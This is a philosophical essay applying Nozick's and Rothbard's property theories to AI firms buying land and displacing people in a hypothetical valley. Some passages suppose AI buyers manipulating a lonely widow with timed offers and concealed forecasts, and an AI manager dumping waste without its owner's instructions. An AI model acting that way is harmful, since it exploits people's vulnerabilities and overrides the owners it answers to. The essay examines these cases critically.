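Nozick has an unusually permissive account of what makes a choice voluntary. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is, ranked from A to Z and from A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry each other. B and B′ would each have preferred one of them but settle for each other, and so on until Z and Z′ can marry only each other or nobody. Z and Z′ would each have preferred any of the other 25. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because the people who narrowed their options only did what they had a right to do.

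He then applies this to a worker who must take a bad job or starve. Whether the worker chooses voluntarily depends on who or what removed the better options. The choice is still voluntary if nature removed them, or if other people did so while acting voluntarily and within their rights. So the fruit picker voluntarily accepts $0.25 an hour from the robot's owner. The last of the 250 sellers also sells voluntarily, even if she gave up only after her neighbours had gone and the school had closed. She wanted the valley as it used to be, but that required her neighbours to stay, and they had the right to leave.

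G. A. Cohen objected that people don't use the word "forced" like this. He described two farmers who each put up a fence that blocks a villager's usual path. One villager had a legal right of way, while the other had been walking there only because the farmer didn't mind. Nozick has to say that the first villager is forced to take another route and the second isn't, even though both face the same obstacle and detour. Cohen's simpler example is a rightly convicted prisoner. Locking him in his cell doesn't violate his rights, but it would be absurd to conclude that he stays there voluntarily.

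Cohen seems right that the seller who had no decent alternative was forced to sell, in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not her neighbours and the firms behaved properly. People who defend a market outcome often cite everyone's agreement to it as separate evidence that nobody did wrong. Nozick can't use this argument, because on his definition, calling the sales voluntary already assumes that the firms stayed within their rights.

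But Cohen hasn't shown that the firms did anything wrong either. Nozick mentions a person on a desert island who has to work to survive. She is forced to work, if anyone is, but no one has wronged her. So Nozick could stop calling forced sales voluntary and still hold that they are valid unless someone used wrongful means to bring them about.

### Pressure on the holdouts

Even so, Nozick doesn't accept everything a buyer could do with lawful purchases. In a footnote he worries about someone who buys all the land around an enemy, so that the enemy can't leave home without trespassing. Buying exit rights in advance wouldn't protect the victim, because a rich enough buyer could always buy a wider ring of land. Nozick adds that a theory of justice shouldn't depend on whether the victim has a helicopter. The firms own 250 farms, so some of the 50 holdouts are probably surrounded in this way.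 On Nozick's view, the proviso would then require the firms to let them through, though he doesn't treat the purchases themselves as aggression.

Nozick also restricts what people may charge for leaving someone alone. Suppose a firm tells a holdout that it will build a wall that shades her field unless she pays $20,000. If the firm wants the wall only as a way to get her money, Nozick calls the deal an unproductive exchange. It leaves her no better off than if the firm had never existed, and she would be no worse off if everyone knew that such deals were impossible. The firm may charge her only for what it gives up by not building, which is nothing. If it really wanted a solar tower there, it could fairly charge her for giving that up.

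Rothbard thought this rule banned far too much. In his example, Jim is about to marry Susan when Bob wins her away. Jim would be much better off if Bob had never existed, but surely Bob hasn't committed a crime. The example doesn't count against Nozick's rule, which applies to people who charge others for not doing something and who planned to do it only so that they could charge. Bob wasn't selling anything and wanted to marry Susan. For the same reason, the rule doesn't help the 700 non-owners. They would be better off without the AI firms, but the firms want the land for solar panels and aren't asking anybody to pay them to go away.

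### Honest persuasion by a cleverer party

A sale is invalid if the buyer gets it by fraud. Both Nozick and Rothbard count some lies as fraud, but neither says much about a buyer who tells no lies and is much better at persuading than any human.

Moravec expected companies like that. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), fully automated corporations compete for choosy human customers around the middle of this century. He thought governments could build corporate law into their character so that they wouldn't want to cheat, though they might sometimes interpret the law creatively. Even so, they would study human psychology in ever more detail to win customers, and end up steering people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Earlier in the essay, he says that automation can replace workers, but that owners stay owners unless they sell out. He doesn't connect the two passages,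 but together they suggest that people's safety would depend on refusing to sell to buyers who were very good at persuading them.

Suppose a firm wants to buy a farm whose owner has refused to sell. Everything it tells her is true. But it knows from her messages that she has been lonely since her husband died, so it offers her a flat near her daughter in the week when its model predicts she is most likely to accept. It expects the farm to triple in value in ten years and doesn't tell her. Has it defrauded her?

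On Rothbard's theory, a firm that chooses a good moment to offer to buy a farm almost certainly doesn't violate the owner's rights. Rothbard holds that only a concrete physical invasion of someone's person or property may be illegal, and choosing when to make an offer is not one. He doesn't count even an outright lie as a crime unless the liar also breaks a contract to transfer property. The firm would be a thief if it took the farm and paid with a forged cheque.

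Some people in the rising-tide debate would treat irresistible persuasion as a kind of mind control, and therefore as theft. This seems right for a message that would make anyone sign anything. But most persuasion would be much milder, and hard to distinguish from the advertising and salesmanship that everyone already allows. Mild persuasion could still be enough to displace people. If a firm persuades one in fifty of the remaining owners to sell each year, it will have nearly two thirds of the land after fifty years, and no court would recognise any single conversation as mind control.

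Moravec's comparison points to a different solution. A toddler can't sell a house, even to an honest buyer, because the toddler doesn't understand what a sale is. If adults were like toddlers compared to AIs, perhaps they couldn't validly sell to AIs either. But that would take away adults' right to sell their property to whomever they choose, which libertarians care about a great deal, and Nozick firmly opposes protecting people from their own decisions. He says that someone who is afraid of agreeing to something foolish can arrange in advance, by contract for example, that she won't be able to. A holdout could put her farm in a trust that bars any sale for a century. That would protect her quite well if she did it before she met the firm's salesman and if nobody could persuade the trustees to allow a sale.

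One could also ask whether the seller would still agree if she knew the buyer's methods, though this is too broad as a definition of fraud. The widow might well change her mind if she saw the model's forecast of her weakest week. But Walt Disney's company bought much of its Florida land through shell companies in the 1960s, because owners would have asked for more if they had known who was buying, and few people think those purchases were theft. Still, there is usually something wrong with a plan for acquiring land if the whole plan depends on the sellers never finding out about it.

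### Jefferson's letter to Harrison

Thomas Jefferson described such a plan while he was president, in a private letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory. *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803* explains how the government could get land from the Native American nations, mostly by trade. As game became scarce, the government would encourage them to take up farming and weaving, so that they would see their forests as surplus. Government trading houses would sell to them at cost, and private traders, who couldn't match that, would leave. Jefferson would be glad to see influential people among them run up debts at the trading houses, because when debts grew too large to pay, the debtors "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Settlements would gradually surround the nations, whose members would become US citizens or move beyond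 the Mississippi.

An AI firm could copy most of these steps without using force. It could sell better and cheaper goods than anyone in the valley, offer generous loans to farmers who wanted them, accept land in payment, and buy the fields around anyone who still refused to sell. Neither Nozick nor Rothbard would call any one of these steps aggression, though under Nozick's footnote the firm would have to let the last holdouts leave through its land.

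The prices in the letter are also uncomfortably like what AIs could afford to pay. Jefferson writes that the Kaskaskia had shrunk to a few families, and that for "a small price to us" the government could buy their whole country by giving them good farmland, a fence and an annuity that would keep every one of them comfortable. An AI firm could make each of the 250 sellers comfortable for life just as cheaply, but their grandchildren would not inherit the land, only whatever was left of the money.

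But the letter is poor evidence that trade alone could have done it. Jefferson writes that the nations must see by now that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that if any of them took up arms, he would seize all of its land and drive it across the Mississippi as an example to the others. A debtor whose creditor has an army has reasons to hand over land that no borrower in the valley has. Also, individuals ran up the debts, while the land generally belonged to the whole nation. Nozick would not accept as just a transfer in which people settle private debts with property that isn't theirs alone.

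Jefferson also told Harrison to keep the plan secret, especially from the people whose land Jefferson wanted. He evidently expected them to borrow less if they knew what the loans were for. The firms in the valley have no army and make no threats, so concealment is the part of Jefferson's method they could most easily use. It is also the part that libertarian theory addresses least.

### Noise, smoke and waste heat

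Libertarians are much less tolerant of physical side effects than of effects on prices. In their view, a homeowner has no complaint if a new data centre takes $20,000 off the value of her house by outbidding the local employer for electricity, but she does if the noise of its cooling fans takes off the same amount, because the noise enters her property.

In principle, this gives the valley's people strong leverage over the firms. Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, which spreads beyond its owner's land. An AI industry that ran on nuclear power and used 100 times as much energy as humanity does now would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The heat would reach the 700 non-owners as well as the holdouts. The non-owners have no land, but they own their bodies, so this is the first thing the firms do that could clearly violate their rights.

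How much protection holdouts get depends on whether a firm may act without permission and pay afterwards. Nozick starts from the idea that it should get permission first. Suppose a holdout would put up with a firm's noise for $10,000, and the firm would pay up to $50,000 to make it. If they negotiate, they will settle on a price in between. If the firm may make the noise and then compensate her, it pays $10,000 and keeps the other $40,000 of benefit, which Nozick thinks is unfair. Some acts are also frightening even when everyone is sure of being paid. His example is a man who announces that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does.

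But nobody can get permission from everyone they might affect, and Nozick doesn't want to forbid every accident. He would therefore let people cross a boundary and pay afterwards if people don't fear the act, its benefits are large, and getting agreement in advance would be impossible or very expensive. The payment has to leave the victim no worse off than she would otherwise have been, assuming she takes sensible steps to limit the damage. He suggests that society allow polluting activities that do more good than harm and make the beneficiaries pay. For instance, airlines could soundproof the houses near an airport and pay the owners for any remaining loss in value.

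AIs would make this exception harder to justify. It rests largely on the cost of reaching agreements, and an AI firm could negotiate with all 1,000 residents at once for almost nothing. Nozick says explicitly that the obstacle to consent must be something other than the victim's refusal. So the better AIs got at bargaining, the more often they would need permission under his reasoning, and a stubborn holdout could refuse. He doesn't seem to have wanted that for pollution, since he says that banning all of it would exclude too much.

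*Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* looks far stricter. Rothbard treats visible smoke and bad smells as invasions even if they do no further harm, and he would let the victim stop them altogether. In his example, a railway's smoke does $100,000 of damage to an orchard, but the farmer may love the orchard too much to part with it for less than $1 million. The farmer doesn't have to accept $100,000 in compensation. He can get a court order, and the railway has to meet his price or stop.

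However, Rothbard adds conditions that take back much of this. If a polluter was there first, it has acquired a right to keep polluting at the same level. An airport built among empty fields may keep making its original amount of noise when people later build houses nearby. Pollution that people can't see, smell or feel doesn't count as an invasion unless the victim proves that it harmed her. She has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this particular polluter caused the harm, and statistics aren't enough. When another writer complained that such proof is almost always impossible, Rothbard answered that in that case "we must assent uncomplainingly". The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *EconLog Book Club* that these conditions in practice cancel Rothbard's earlier hard line on pollution.

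These rules would suit an AI industry very well. They would restrict smoke from chimneys, but most of what a data centre gives off is invisible. Moravec expected automated companies to move to cheap sites that humans find too hot, too dry or too remote. The companies would be the first users there, so people who lost their homes in the valley and moved out to the desert would find that the firms had already acquired the right to heat it. In the valley, the residents came first, so the firms would start with no such right, but the residents would still have to prove which of 100 firms had made them ill.

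Rothbard also rejects the rule that employers must pay for their employees' wrongs. He holds that only whoever committed the wrong is liable, and that only individuals act, not corporations. If an AI manager decides to dump waste without instructions from its human owner, the victims might be able to sue only the AI, which under present law owns nothing. A court could avoid this by treating the AI as the owner's tool, like a machine the owner started and left running, so that the owner did the dumping. That is probably the better reading of Rothbard while AIs are property. It wouldn't apply to an AI that owned itself, but such an AI could have its own money to pay damages.

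### A structure that dims the Sun

Suppose next that the firms leave the valley's air alone and put their solar collectors in space, where they block 1 per cent of the sunlight headed for Earth. This would cool the planet by perhaps one or two degrees. Because of global warming, some people might welcome this, but a farmer at the cold edge of the wheat belt would lose part of her crop.

The firms' obvious defence is that nothing has crossed the farmer's boundary. Unlike smoke, which lands on a field, a shadow is only the absence of light. Nobody owned that light when the collectors caught it millions of kilometres away, just as the farmer doesn't own rain that falls on the next valley.

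Nozick discusses a similar case in his pages on pollution but leaves it open. He imagines someone who sends all his fumes so high that they enter nobody's airspace and only turn the sky a murky grey-green. He says that this would be undesirable but that nothing in his discussion rules it out, and he refuses to call it an effect dumped on people's eyes. But dimmer sunlight also makes crops fail and bodies cold, so he could treat it as an effect on property and persons. If he did, his rule on compensation would apply, and the firms would have to compensate the farmer for her lost wheat and extra heating. They could probably afford to, and might also supply her with lamps, since they would have collected vastly more energy than she lost.

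This would protect non-owners better than the rules on buying and selling do. Everyone harmed by the cold would have a claim, whether or not they owned land. The rule also gets stricter as the dimming gets worse. Some injuries can't be compensated, and Nozick says that acts that inflict them are in effect forbidden, because nobody could pay the compensation owed. A swarm of collectors that blocked half the sunlight would kill most people on Earth. Even announcing a smaller swarm might cause the kind of general fear that he considers a reason to prohibit an act outright.

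The farmer may be worse off under Rothbard's rule, although Rothbard would have shut down a smoky factory next door without hesitation. His rule requires an invasion, and he holds that a landowner owns only the lower zone of air she needs to use her land. He says that nobody has a right to clean air, only a right not to have an aggressor pollute it, and it would be natural to add that nobody has a right to sunlight.

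Rothbard's own theory of property offers a solution. He holds that people acquire unowned natural resources by being the first to use them, and he applies this to radio frequencies as well as land. A station that starts broadcasting on an unused frequency comes to own it, and anyone who disrupts the signal violates its property rights. Farmers have used sunlight for some ten thousand years, so they could argue that they have acquired a right to keep receiving it. English law has a similar rule for buildings, whose owners can gain a right to the light that has reached their windows for 20 years. The analogy with radio is imperfect because a station makes its own signal, while farmers don't make sunlight. However, Rothbard also lets farmers own soil that they didn't make.

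Even if she wins this argument, she may still lose because there are so many firms. If 100 firms each block a hundredth of the missing 1 per cent, no single firm does any damage that she could detect, let alone prove beyond reasonable doubt. Under Rothbard's conditions she would lose all 100 lawsuits, even though the firms together had caused her to lose the wheat. Nozick saw this problem with ordinary pollution, where nobody would find it worthwhile to sue over a 20-cent loss, and he proposed that lawyers sue on behalf of everybody affected. That would help to collect compensation, but it wouldn't settle which firms have to stop if their combined effect is too dangerous to allow at any price. Elsewhere he discusses people who punish wrongdoers by unreliable methods and endanger the public only because there are so many of them. He concludes that others may join together to forbid the combined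 activity, but that nobody has the right to choose which of the punishers may continue.

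## Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso applied to AI owners

Almost everything the AI firms do in the valley is permissible only because they own the land. But a libertarian also has to explain how anyone came to own land that nobody made. Nozick's explanation has a condition, and if the firms don't meet it, they own less than the land register shows.

The condition goes back to John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke thought that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and that people come to own parts of it by working on them. Someone who gathers acorns owns them, and someone who ploughs a field owns it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Nobody can complain when a neighbour takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river remains.

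Locke thought people could easily meet this condition in the first ages of the world, since one man can't plough all the land or consume more than a small part of what grows on it. These limits of the human body don't apply to a firm that can plough as much land as it has robots for, or to a data centre that can use almost any amount of power. Locke also argued that farmers who enclose land help everyone else. Ten cultivated acres yield at least as much as a hundred wild ones, so the farmer in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. This argument holds for a wheat field, but a hectare of solar panels that powers machines making chips for other machines adds nothing to the human food supply.

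### Which losses count

Nozick saw that a strict reading of Locke's proviso might make all private land illegitimate. Eventually someone finds no land left to claim. Whoever took the last plot made her worse off, so he had no right to take it. But then the person who took the plot before his left him with nothing he could rightfully claim, so that person had no right to take it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

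Nozick answered the objection by distinguishing between losing the chance to own something and losing the use of it. When a farmer fences a wood, his neighbours can no longer claim it, and any who gathered firewood there have to stop. Nozick's proviso, which is weaker than the strict reading of Locke, counts only the loss of firewood. Someone who can't claim any land may still have plenty of land to use, so the objection no longer rules out the first farmer's claim. Crowding can also matter, if the remaining woods fill up with people looking for firewood.

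The proviso doesn't cover losses from competition, so if the farmer turns his trees into charcoal and undersells the village charcoal burner, the burner has no claim. An owner who would otherwise violate the proviso can comply by compensating the people who lost the use of the property, so that they end up no worse off.

Suppose an AI firm claims an unowned wood where 30 families gather nuts worth $300 a year to each family. The firm can let them keep gathering, or it can pay each family $300 a year. One family had planned to claim the wood itself and sell it for a million dollars, but the firm owes that family the same $300 a year as the others. The firm doesn't have to share its profits, and if its own nuts then halve the market price, it owes the local nut seller nothing for her lost income.

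### The historical shadow

Nozick applies the proviso to later owners as well as first claimants, so it covers the AI firms even though people owned all the land in the valley long before the firms arrived. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, then nobody may appropriate some of it and buy the rest. Nozick thinks every owner's title includes this "historical shadow" of the proviso.

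Nozick's best-known example is a water hole. A person may not appropriate the only one in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nor may an owner do so if he had one water hole among many and the others later dried up. The proviso still limits his rights, even though he acquired the hole fairly and did nothing to cause the drought. (Nozick says in a note that the case would be different if the owner's special precautions had kept his hole from drying up.) Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea as a trespasser.

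By contrast, Nozick says a medical researcher doesn't violate the proviso if she makes a drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on her own terms, even though patients may die without it. Neither does someone who buys her whole supply. The patients need the drug as badly as the travellers need the water, but there would have been no drug without the researcher, whereas the travellers would have had the water if nobody had claimed it.

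Nozick holds that the owner of the last water hole never had a right to keep thirsty people away from it, rather than having a right that the emergency overrides. So even if a firm owns the orchard, a guard who drags a starving man out of it may be the aggressor. An AI trained never to violate property rights could therefore violate them if it relied on the land register to decide whom an owner may exclude.

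### One buyer or a hundred

The proviso most clearly applies to a single AI that buys all 300 farms when the residents have no other land they can use. Nozick thought such purchases would almost never happen, because buying up a scarce good raises the price of what remains. He could imagine an exception in which a buyer secretly makes offers to all the owners at once, and each sells in the belief that he can easily buy more from the others. A human tycoon would find this hard to organise, but an AI could send 300 personal offers in the same second. Rising prices also wouldn't stop an AI that could earn more from every hectare than any farmer could.

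In the valley case, however, none of the hundred firms controls the whole supply of anything. Nozick says that an owner may not use his property, "in coordination with others or independently of them", to push others below their baseline, the situation we compare theirs with to decide whether an appropriation has made them worse off. The quoted phrase might mean only that acting alone is no excuse for an owner who does all the damage himself. Or it might mean that many owners can violate the proviso together without having agreed on anything.

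The broader interpretation seems more plausible. Nozick discusses a buyer who ends up with all the water, and says that the buyer's original appropriation was fine but that its combination with all the later transfers and actions violates the proviso. Also, if the proviso covered only single owners, a water company could escape it by splitting into a hundred companies that each owned one water hole and turned the travellers away.

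In *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, Josh Milburn uses an example to work out who would have to pay compensation. Smith and Jones each own something that harms Adams. Neither holding alone would push Adams below the baseline, but together they do, and compensating Adams would take £10,000. The fairest arrangement is for each owner to pay £5,000. But if Smith pays the full amount, Jones's ownership becomes legitimate too, and even a stranger could pay on their behalf. If nobody pays, both owners hold their property unjustly.

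By this reasoning, a hungry resident wouldn't have to prove which of the hundred firms had deprived her of food, as she would if she sued them over pollution under Rothbard's rules. Every firm that contributed would have a defective title until somebody fed her, though each would prefer that another firm or a charity do it. The proviso also applies to human owners. A holdout who rents out four fifths of her hectare for solar panels helps keep others off the land, so her title may be defective too.

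### Lost wages and lost land

The 700 non-owners' most obvious loss is their wages. Nozick's proviso doesn't cover lost wages, just as it doesn't cover the charcoal burner's lost sales, so it wouldn't help the non-owners if they had lost nothing else.

But before the firms arrived, private property had already taken away the non-owners' freedom to look for food anywhere in the valley. Nozick thought it could do so without making people worse off, because it puts resources in the hands of those who use them most productively, encourages experiments, and lets people whom one employer dislikes find work with another. Someone without land gets most of these benefits by earning a wage and buying cheap goods with it. Her job used to more than make up for the land she couldn't use, but it may not once her wage no longer buys enough food. If it doesn't, the owners' rights shrink.

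Nozick doesn't make this argument, but it closely resembles his example of a drought that dries up every water hole in a desert except one. Before the drought, the owner of that water hole could charge what he liked as long as travellers could drink elsewhere. Landowners could likewise keep people off their fields as long as those people could earn a living some other way, but that alternative can disappear without anyone having done anything wrong.

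The argument gives the non-owners a claim to the use of land, or to something equally good, but not to their lost wages. Suppose, very generously, that without private property each of them could have got enough food from the valley. At 0.2 hectares per person, they need 140 hectares, and the firms have 250. The firms could open 140 hectares to them, or rent that much farmland for them at $50,000 a hectare, for a total of $7 million a year. They could afford this, since their 250 hectares earn $12.5 million. A bookkeeper who used to make $60,000 a year would get the same food as a fruit picker, and the firms wouldn't owe her any of her old salary. The proviso also doesn't entitle the non-owners to jobs or to a say in what happens to the valley.

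The 250 sellers should be able to make the same claim once their money runs out, even though they agreed to give up their own fields, because the proviso is about whether people have been pushed below the baseline. Similarly, no one may throw a castaway back into the sea just because he once sold a house on the island.

### Seabed, asteroids and food that isn't for sale

Locke called the ocean "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind". Under Nozick's proviso, AIs could claim much of it. Hardly anyone uses the deep seabed, so most people would lose only the chance to claim it themselves, which the proviso doesn't count as a harm. If an AI's mining stirred up mud and ruined a fishing ground, the fishing crews would lose the use of it, and the AI would have to compensate them. It would owe nothing to a rival company that had hoped to claim the seabed first, or to a land-based copper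 mine that went bankrupt when the AI started selling metal from the seabed.

Asteroids are an even easier case, since nobody uses them. It isn't clear how much of an asteroid an AI would acquire by landing a robot on it. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole inhabited universe, without settling the question. But the proviso would hardly restrict even the largest claims, because people on Earth would lose nothing they had been using. AIs could own nearly everything in the solar system, and humans' share of wealth could be close to zero, without anyone falling below the baseline.

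Nozick does suggest one limit that might apply. In his example, someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first nobody else is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody would have, so the owner's right might weaken, and Nozick suggests limiting what the owner can bequeath. A limit on bequests wouldn't restrict an AI that never dies. A time limit would work better, and Nozick proposes one for patents on similar grounds. But the limit should roughly match the time others would have needed to make the discovery themselves, and humans without AI might have needed centuries to reach the asteroid belt.

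Suppose an AI learns to make flour from air, seawater and sunlight, takes so little of each that plenty remains for everyone, and refuses to sell any. Like the medical researcher, the AI hasn't violated Nozick's proviso, even if people in the valley are starving and the warehouse is full.

A solar firm next door might have to help them even though it has no food, because its panels cover land where people could have grown some. If nobody will sell them food, money won't compensate them, and the firm may have to take down some panels and let them farm. Buying them flour would be much cheaper for everyone, but the flour maker has no duty to sell to the solar firm either. The flour maker would come under the proviso only if it had deprived people of something they could otherwise have used, such as the farmland under its factory.

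Many libertarians would be unhappy with this result. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian discusses a stranded hiker who will die unless he breaks into an empty cabin, and an inventor who won't lend anyone his device for destroying an incoming asteroid. The cabin and the device might not exist without private property, so on Nozick's comparison neither the hiker nor humanity is clearly worse off. The blog concludes that the proviso should instead protect everyone's equal right to self-preservation. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that even right-libertarians must support workers displaced by automation, but he too goes beyond Nozick's condition by requiring owners to help people escape destitution when they easily can.

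### How low the baseline is

So far the non-owners' claim depends on the assumption that they could have fed themselves if nobody owned the valley. Nozick writes that appropriation must leave people no worse off than they would be, but he asks "than they would be how?" and admits that he hasn't fully worked out this baseline.

Milburn distinguishes two baselines that Nozick's readers have used to judge a person's position. One is a world in which this particular field had stayed unowned, and the other is a world in which nobody had ever appropriated anything. These worlds differ greatly. If only the firms' 250 hectares were unowned, a resident could go there with a steel spade and modern seed potatoes. If there had never been private property, neither might exist.

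Milburn thinks Nozick meant to compare ownership with a world without any appropriation, which would explain why he lists the benefits of private property as a whole. Comparing ownership of a field with leaving just that field unowned would condemn nearly all ownership, since in a crowded world almost any claim leaves somebody worse off. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts that conclusion and holds that nobody owns any natural resources, but Nozick didn't. Nozick's examples also involve things people need to survive, namely drinking water and a castaway's only refuge, and he never objects to someone owning all of a luxury such as emeralds.

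In a world like that, foraging could feed roughly one in 500 of today's 8.3 billion people. Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a computer model in which hunter-gatherers divide each day between hunting and gathering according to what is available, and their numbers rise or fall with how well they eat. With today's climate and fairly advanced foraging tools, the Earth in this model supports about 17 million of them. Earlier estimates based on foraging peoples of the past two centuries were between 7 and 12 million.

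The valley could support slightly more foragers if it had good soil and a long growing season. The highest densities on Zhu and colleagues' map are around three people per square kilometre. The valley covers three square kilometres, so it could support about nine foragers, compared with the 1,000 people who live there now. If it had long winters, the number would be much lower, because foragers would have to live on meat for much of the year, and feeding a person on meat takes far more land.

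These figures may be somewhat too low as a baseline. The model leaves out fishing, and a world without private property might have made some progress over ten thousand years. Milburn describes the baseline as a world that keeps progressing, but extremely slowly. People might also have farmed land in common, a possibility that G. A. Cohen uses against Nozick. But on Nozick's assumptions about how much private property contributes, the world without it would still be very poor.

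### A living or a mouthful of bread

What the firms owe a hungry non-owner depends on how we make the comparison. An individual reading compares her life now with the life she would have had as one of the foragers in an unowned world. She would have had enough to eat, at least in most years, and in the model foragers spend between 3.5 and 5.5 hours a day getting food. So the firms owe her a basic living, although they could presumably ask her to work a few hours for it. The figure of 140 hectares came from applying this reading to 700 people in her position.

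On a collective reading, the baseline is what all 1,000 residents would have had if nobody owned the valley and they all tried to live off it. Food for nine people, divided among 1,000, is about 22 calories a day each, so nearly all of them would starve. A non-owner who starves because the land is covered in solar panels is therefore no worse off than she would have been without private property, and the firms owe her almost nothing.

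Nozick's own writing gives some support to the individual reading. The French socialist Charles Fourier had argued that civilisation deprived people of the freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt, and that society should therefore guarantee everyone a minimum. Nozick replied that this went too far, because compensation would be due only to those, if any, for whom civilisation was a net loss. So he was prepared to look at people one by one. Milburn quotes Cohen making a similar point, that Nozick's argument "demands attention to the fate of each person, taken separately".

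But looking at people one by one doesn't settle how many others we should imagine living alongside them. Nozick's examples don't settle it either, because the water hole apparently has enough water for every traveller and the island has room for the castaway. Suppose instead that 1,000 castaways swim to an island whose land can feed only ten, and whose owner has a warehouse full of imported food. The owner may not push them back into the sea, but if nobody had owned the island, 990 of them would have starved. It is unclear whether the owner owes all 1,000 a living because each of them might have been among the ten.

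A libertarian could reasonably say no. Compensation is supposed to make up for what the owners took, and they can't have taken more from everyone together than the unowned island could provide. On the individual reading, the valley's owners would have to feed 700 people because their predecessors fenced off land that could support nine.

However, the collective reading compares the residents with people who could hardly have existed. Without private property, the valley would never have had 1,000 people, and none of the present residents would have been born, since history would have gone differently and their parents would never have met. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Milburn's solution is to compare a person with a sufficiently similar counterpart in the world without appropriation. That counterpart is alive and, by assumption, one of relatively few people there, so a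 starving resident is clearly worse off.

I would expect a defender of the firms to try one more argument.

Nozick's thirsty travellers have presumably benefited from private property, through boots and maps for example, but he doesn't let the owner of the water hole count those benefits against the harm of going without water. The same reasoning seems to apply to the residents if they starve now, even though the medicine, clothes and years of good wages they got from private property perhaps leave them better off over their lives than any forager.

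### Nozick's confidence in free markets

Nozick expected the proviso to matter only in catastrophes or on desert islands, because the baseline is so low compared with what a society with private property can produce. But high production doesn't help people who can't buy any of what is produced. Someone without wages may go hungrier in a valley full of solar panels than a forager would in a forest, even if the valley is a thousand times as productive.

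Some critics think this has already happened. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall argue that the proviso is not met today. According to a summary by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, they hold that life in small-scale societies is poor and difficult, but that the most disadvantaged people in capitalist states are even worse off. *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* likewise treats life without a state as "a very low bar" and doubts that existing states get everyone over it. If these critics are right, Nozick's claim that markets satisfy the proviso was false even before AI.

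Nozick believed that free markets wouldn't violate the proviso, and he concluded that the proviso would give the state little to do. He called the belief about markets an empirical claim, so evidence could refute it. The displacement of humans by AIs would be a catastrophe caused by a free market. If the belief is false, a minimal state would presumably have to enforce the proviso against landowners, including AI firms.

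### Milburn's warblers

Milburn accepts Nozick's low baseline but argues that it would still protect wild animals, if they have rights. Most of them get nothing from private property. They don't earn wages or buy medicine, so nothing offsets the harm when an owner destroys their habitat. If a company buys a wood and wants to cut it down, it can't compensate the animals with money. It has to improve part of the wood for them or move them somewhere suitable, and if it does neither, it owns the wood unjustly.

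One of his examples is Kiribati, a country of low Pacific islands that rising seas may cover. An islander called Teima has already gained a lot from private property, so Milburn thinks taking her to a country like Australia, perhaps with a little money, would probably satisfy the proviso. The islands' reed warblers have gained nothing from private property, so somebody would have to rescue every bird and find it a better home than the one it lost, to make up for the stress of the journey. Otherwise, in his view, everyone whose property contributes to climate change owns that property unjustly.

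Many libertarians would reject the first step of Milburn's argument, because they deny that animals have rights. Nozick holds that humans do have rights, so people displaced by AIs might seem to have an even better case than the warblers. The closest parallel to the warblers would be a child born in the valley after wages had collapsed, since she would have received very little from the AI economy.

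But humans differ from the warblers in an important way. The warblers already live off an island much as they would if nobody owned anything, and there are roughly as many of them as it can feed. Whether we ask what one warbler would have had or what all of them would have had, the answer is a normal warbler's life. For humans the two answers are very different, because there are nearly 500 times as many of them as the Earth could feed by foraging. On the collective reading, which divides that foraged food among everyone, a firm that covered a wild meadow with solar panels would owe each field mouse a new meadow but each hungry child only a mouthful of bread.

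## Other limits on appropriation, from none to equal shares

Nozick's proviso may entitle a hungry resident to very little food, because it compares her life with life in a very poor world without property. Other philosophers have demanded more of owners, and a few have demanded less. Two nineteenth-century writers had already described the problem that divides these philosophers.

### A fully owned Earth

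In *The Land Question* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that if one person may own a piece of the Earth's surface, other people may own other pieces, until every piece has an owner. Everyone else would then be a trespasser wherever they stood, and "might equitably be expelled from the earth altogether" if the owners refused them a resting place.

Spencer thought this showed that land can't be private property. He held that everyone may do as they like provided they leave others the same freedom, and someone who needs permission to stand anywhere isn't as free as the person who gives it. He proposed instead that society own all the land, pay the present owners for their improvements, and rent out the farms to competing tenants. He later withdrew the argument, and the American economist Henry George attacked him for it in *Recantation*.

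The 700 non-owners are already in the position Spencer described, and the 250 sellers have joined them. The firms could clear most of the valley just by letting the leases run out.

George had earlier explained why landless people might have nothing to offer the owners in return for staying. In *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he supposes that the worst land in use yields 20 for a given amount of labour and capital, just enough to cover wages and interest. A field that yields 30 therefore earns its owner 10 in rent. If inventions then save a tenth of the labour and capital, land that yields 18 becomes worth farming. Rent on the better field rises to 12, and wages stay the same.

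George then imagines that machines make all labour unnecessary. All income goes to landowners as rent, and wages and interest fall to zero, so even someone who owned machines but no land would earn nothing. Anybody without land lives "at the whim or by the mercy of the land owners", who might keep a few people for amusement or out of charity.

He was too pessimistic about the century that followed, when wages rose a great deal. But workers were still necessary then, and his extreme case assumes they no longer are.

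### No limit at all

Some libertarians think people can own land without leaving anything for others. Mises Wire's *Locke vs. Cohen vs. Rothbard on Homesteading* quotes Rothbard's argument that nobody creates matter. A sculptor owns a statue even though nature made the stone, and a pioneer who clears a field has transformed the soil in the same way. On this view, people who demand a share of the land are demanding a share of the pioneer's work, because nobody was using the land before he came.

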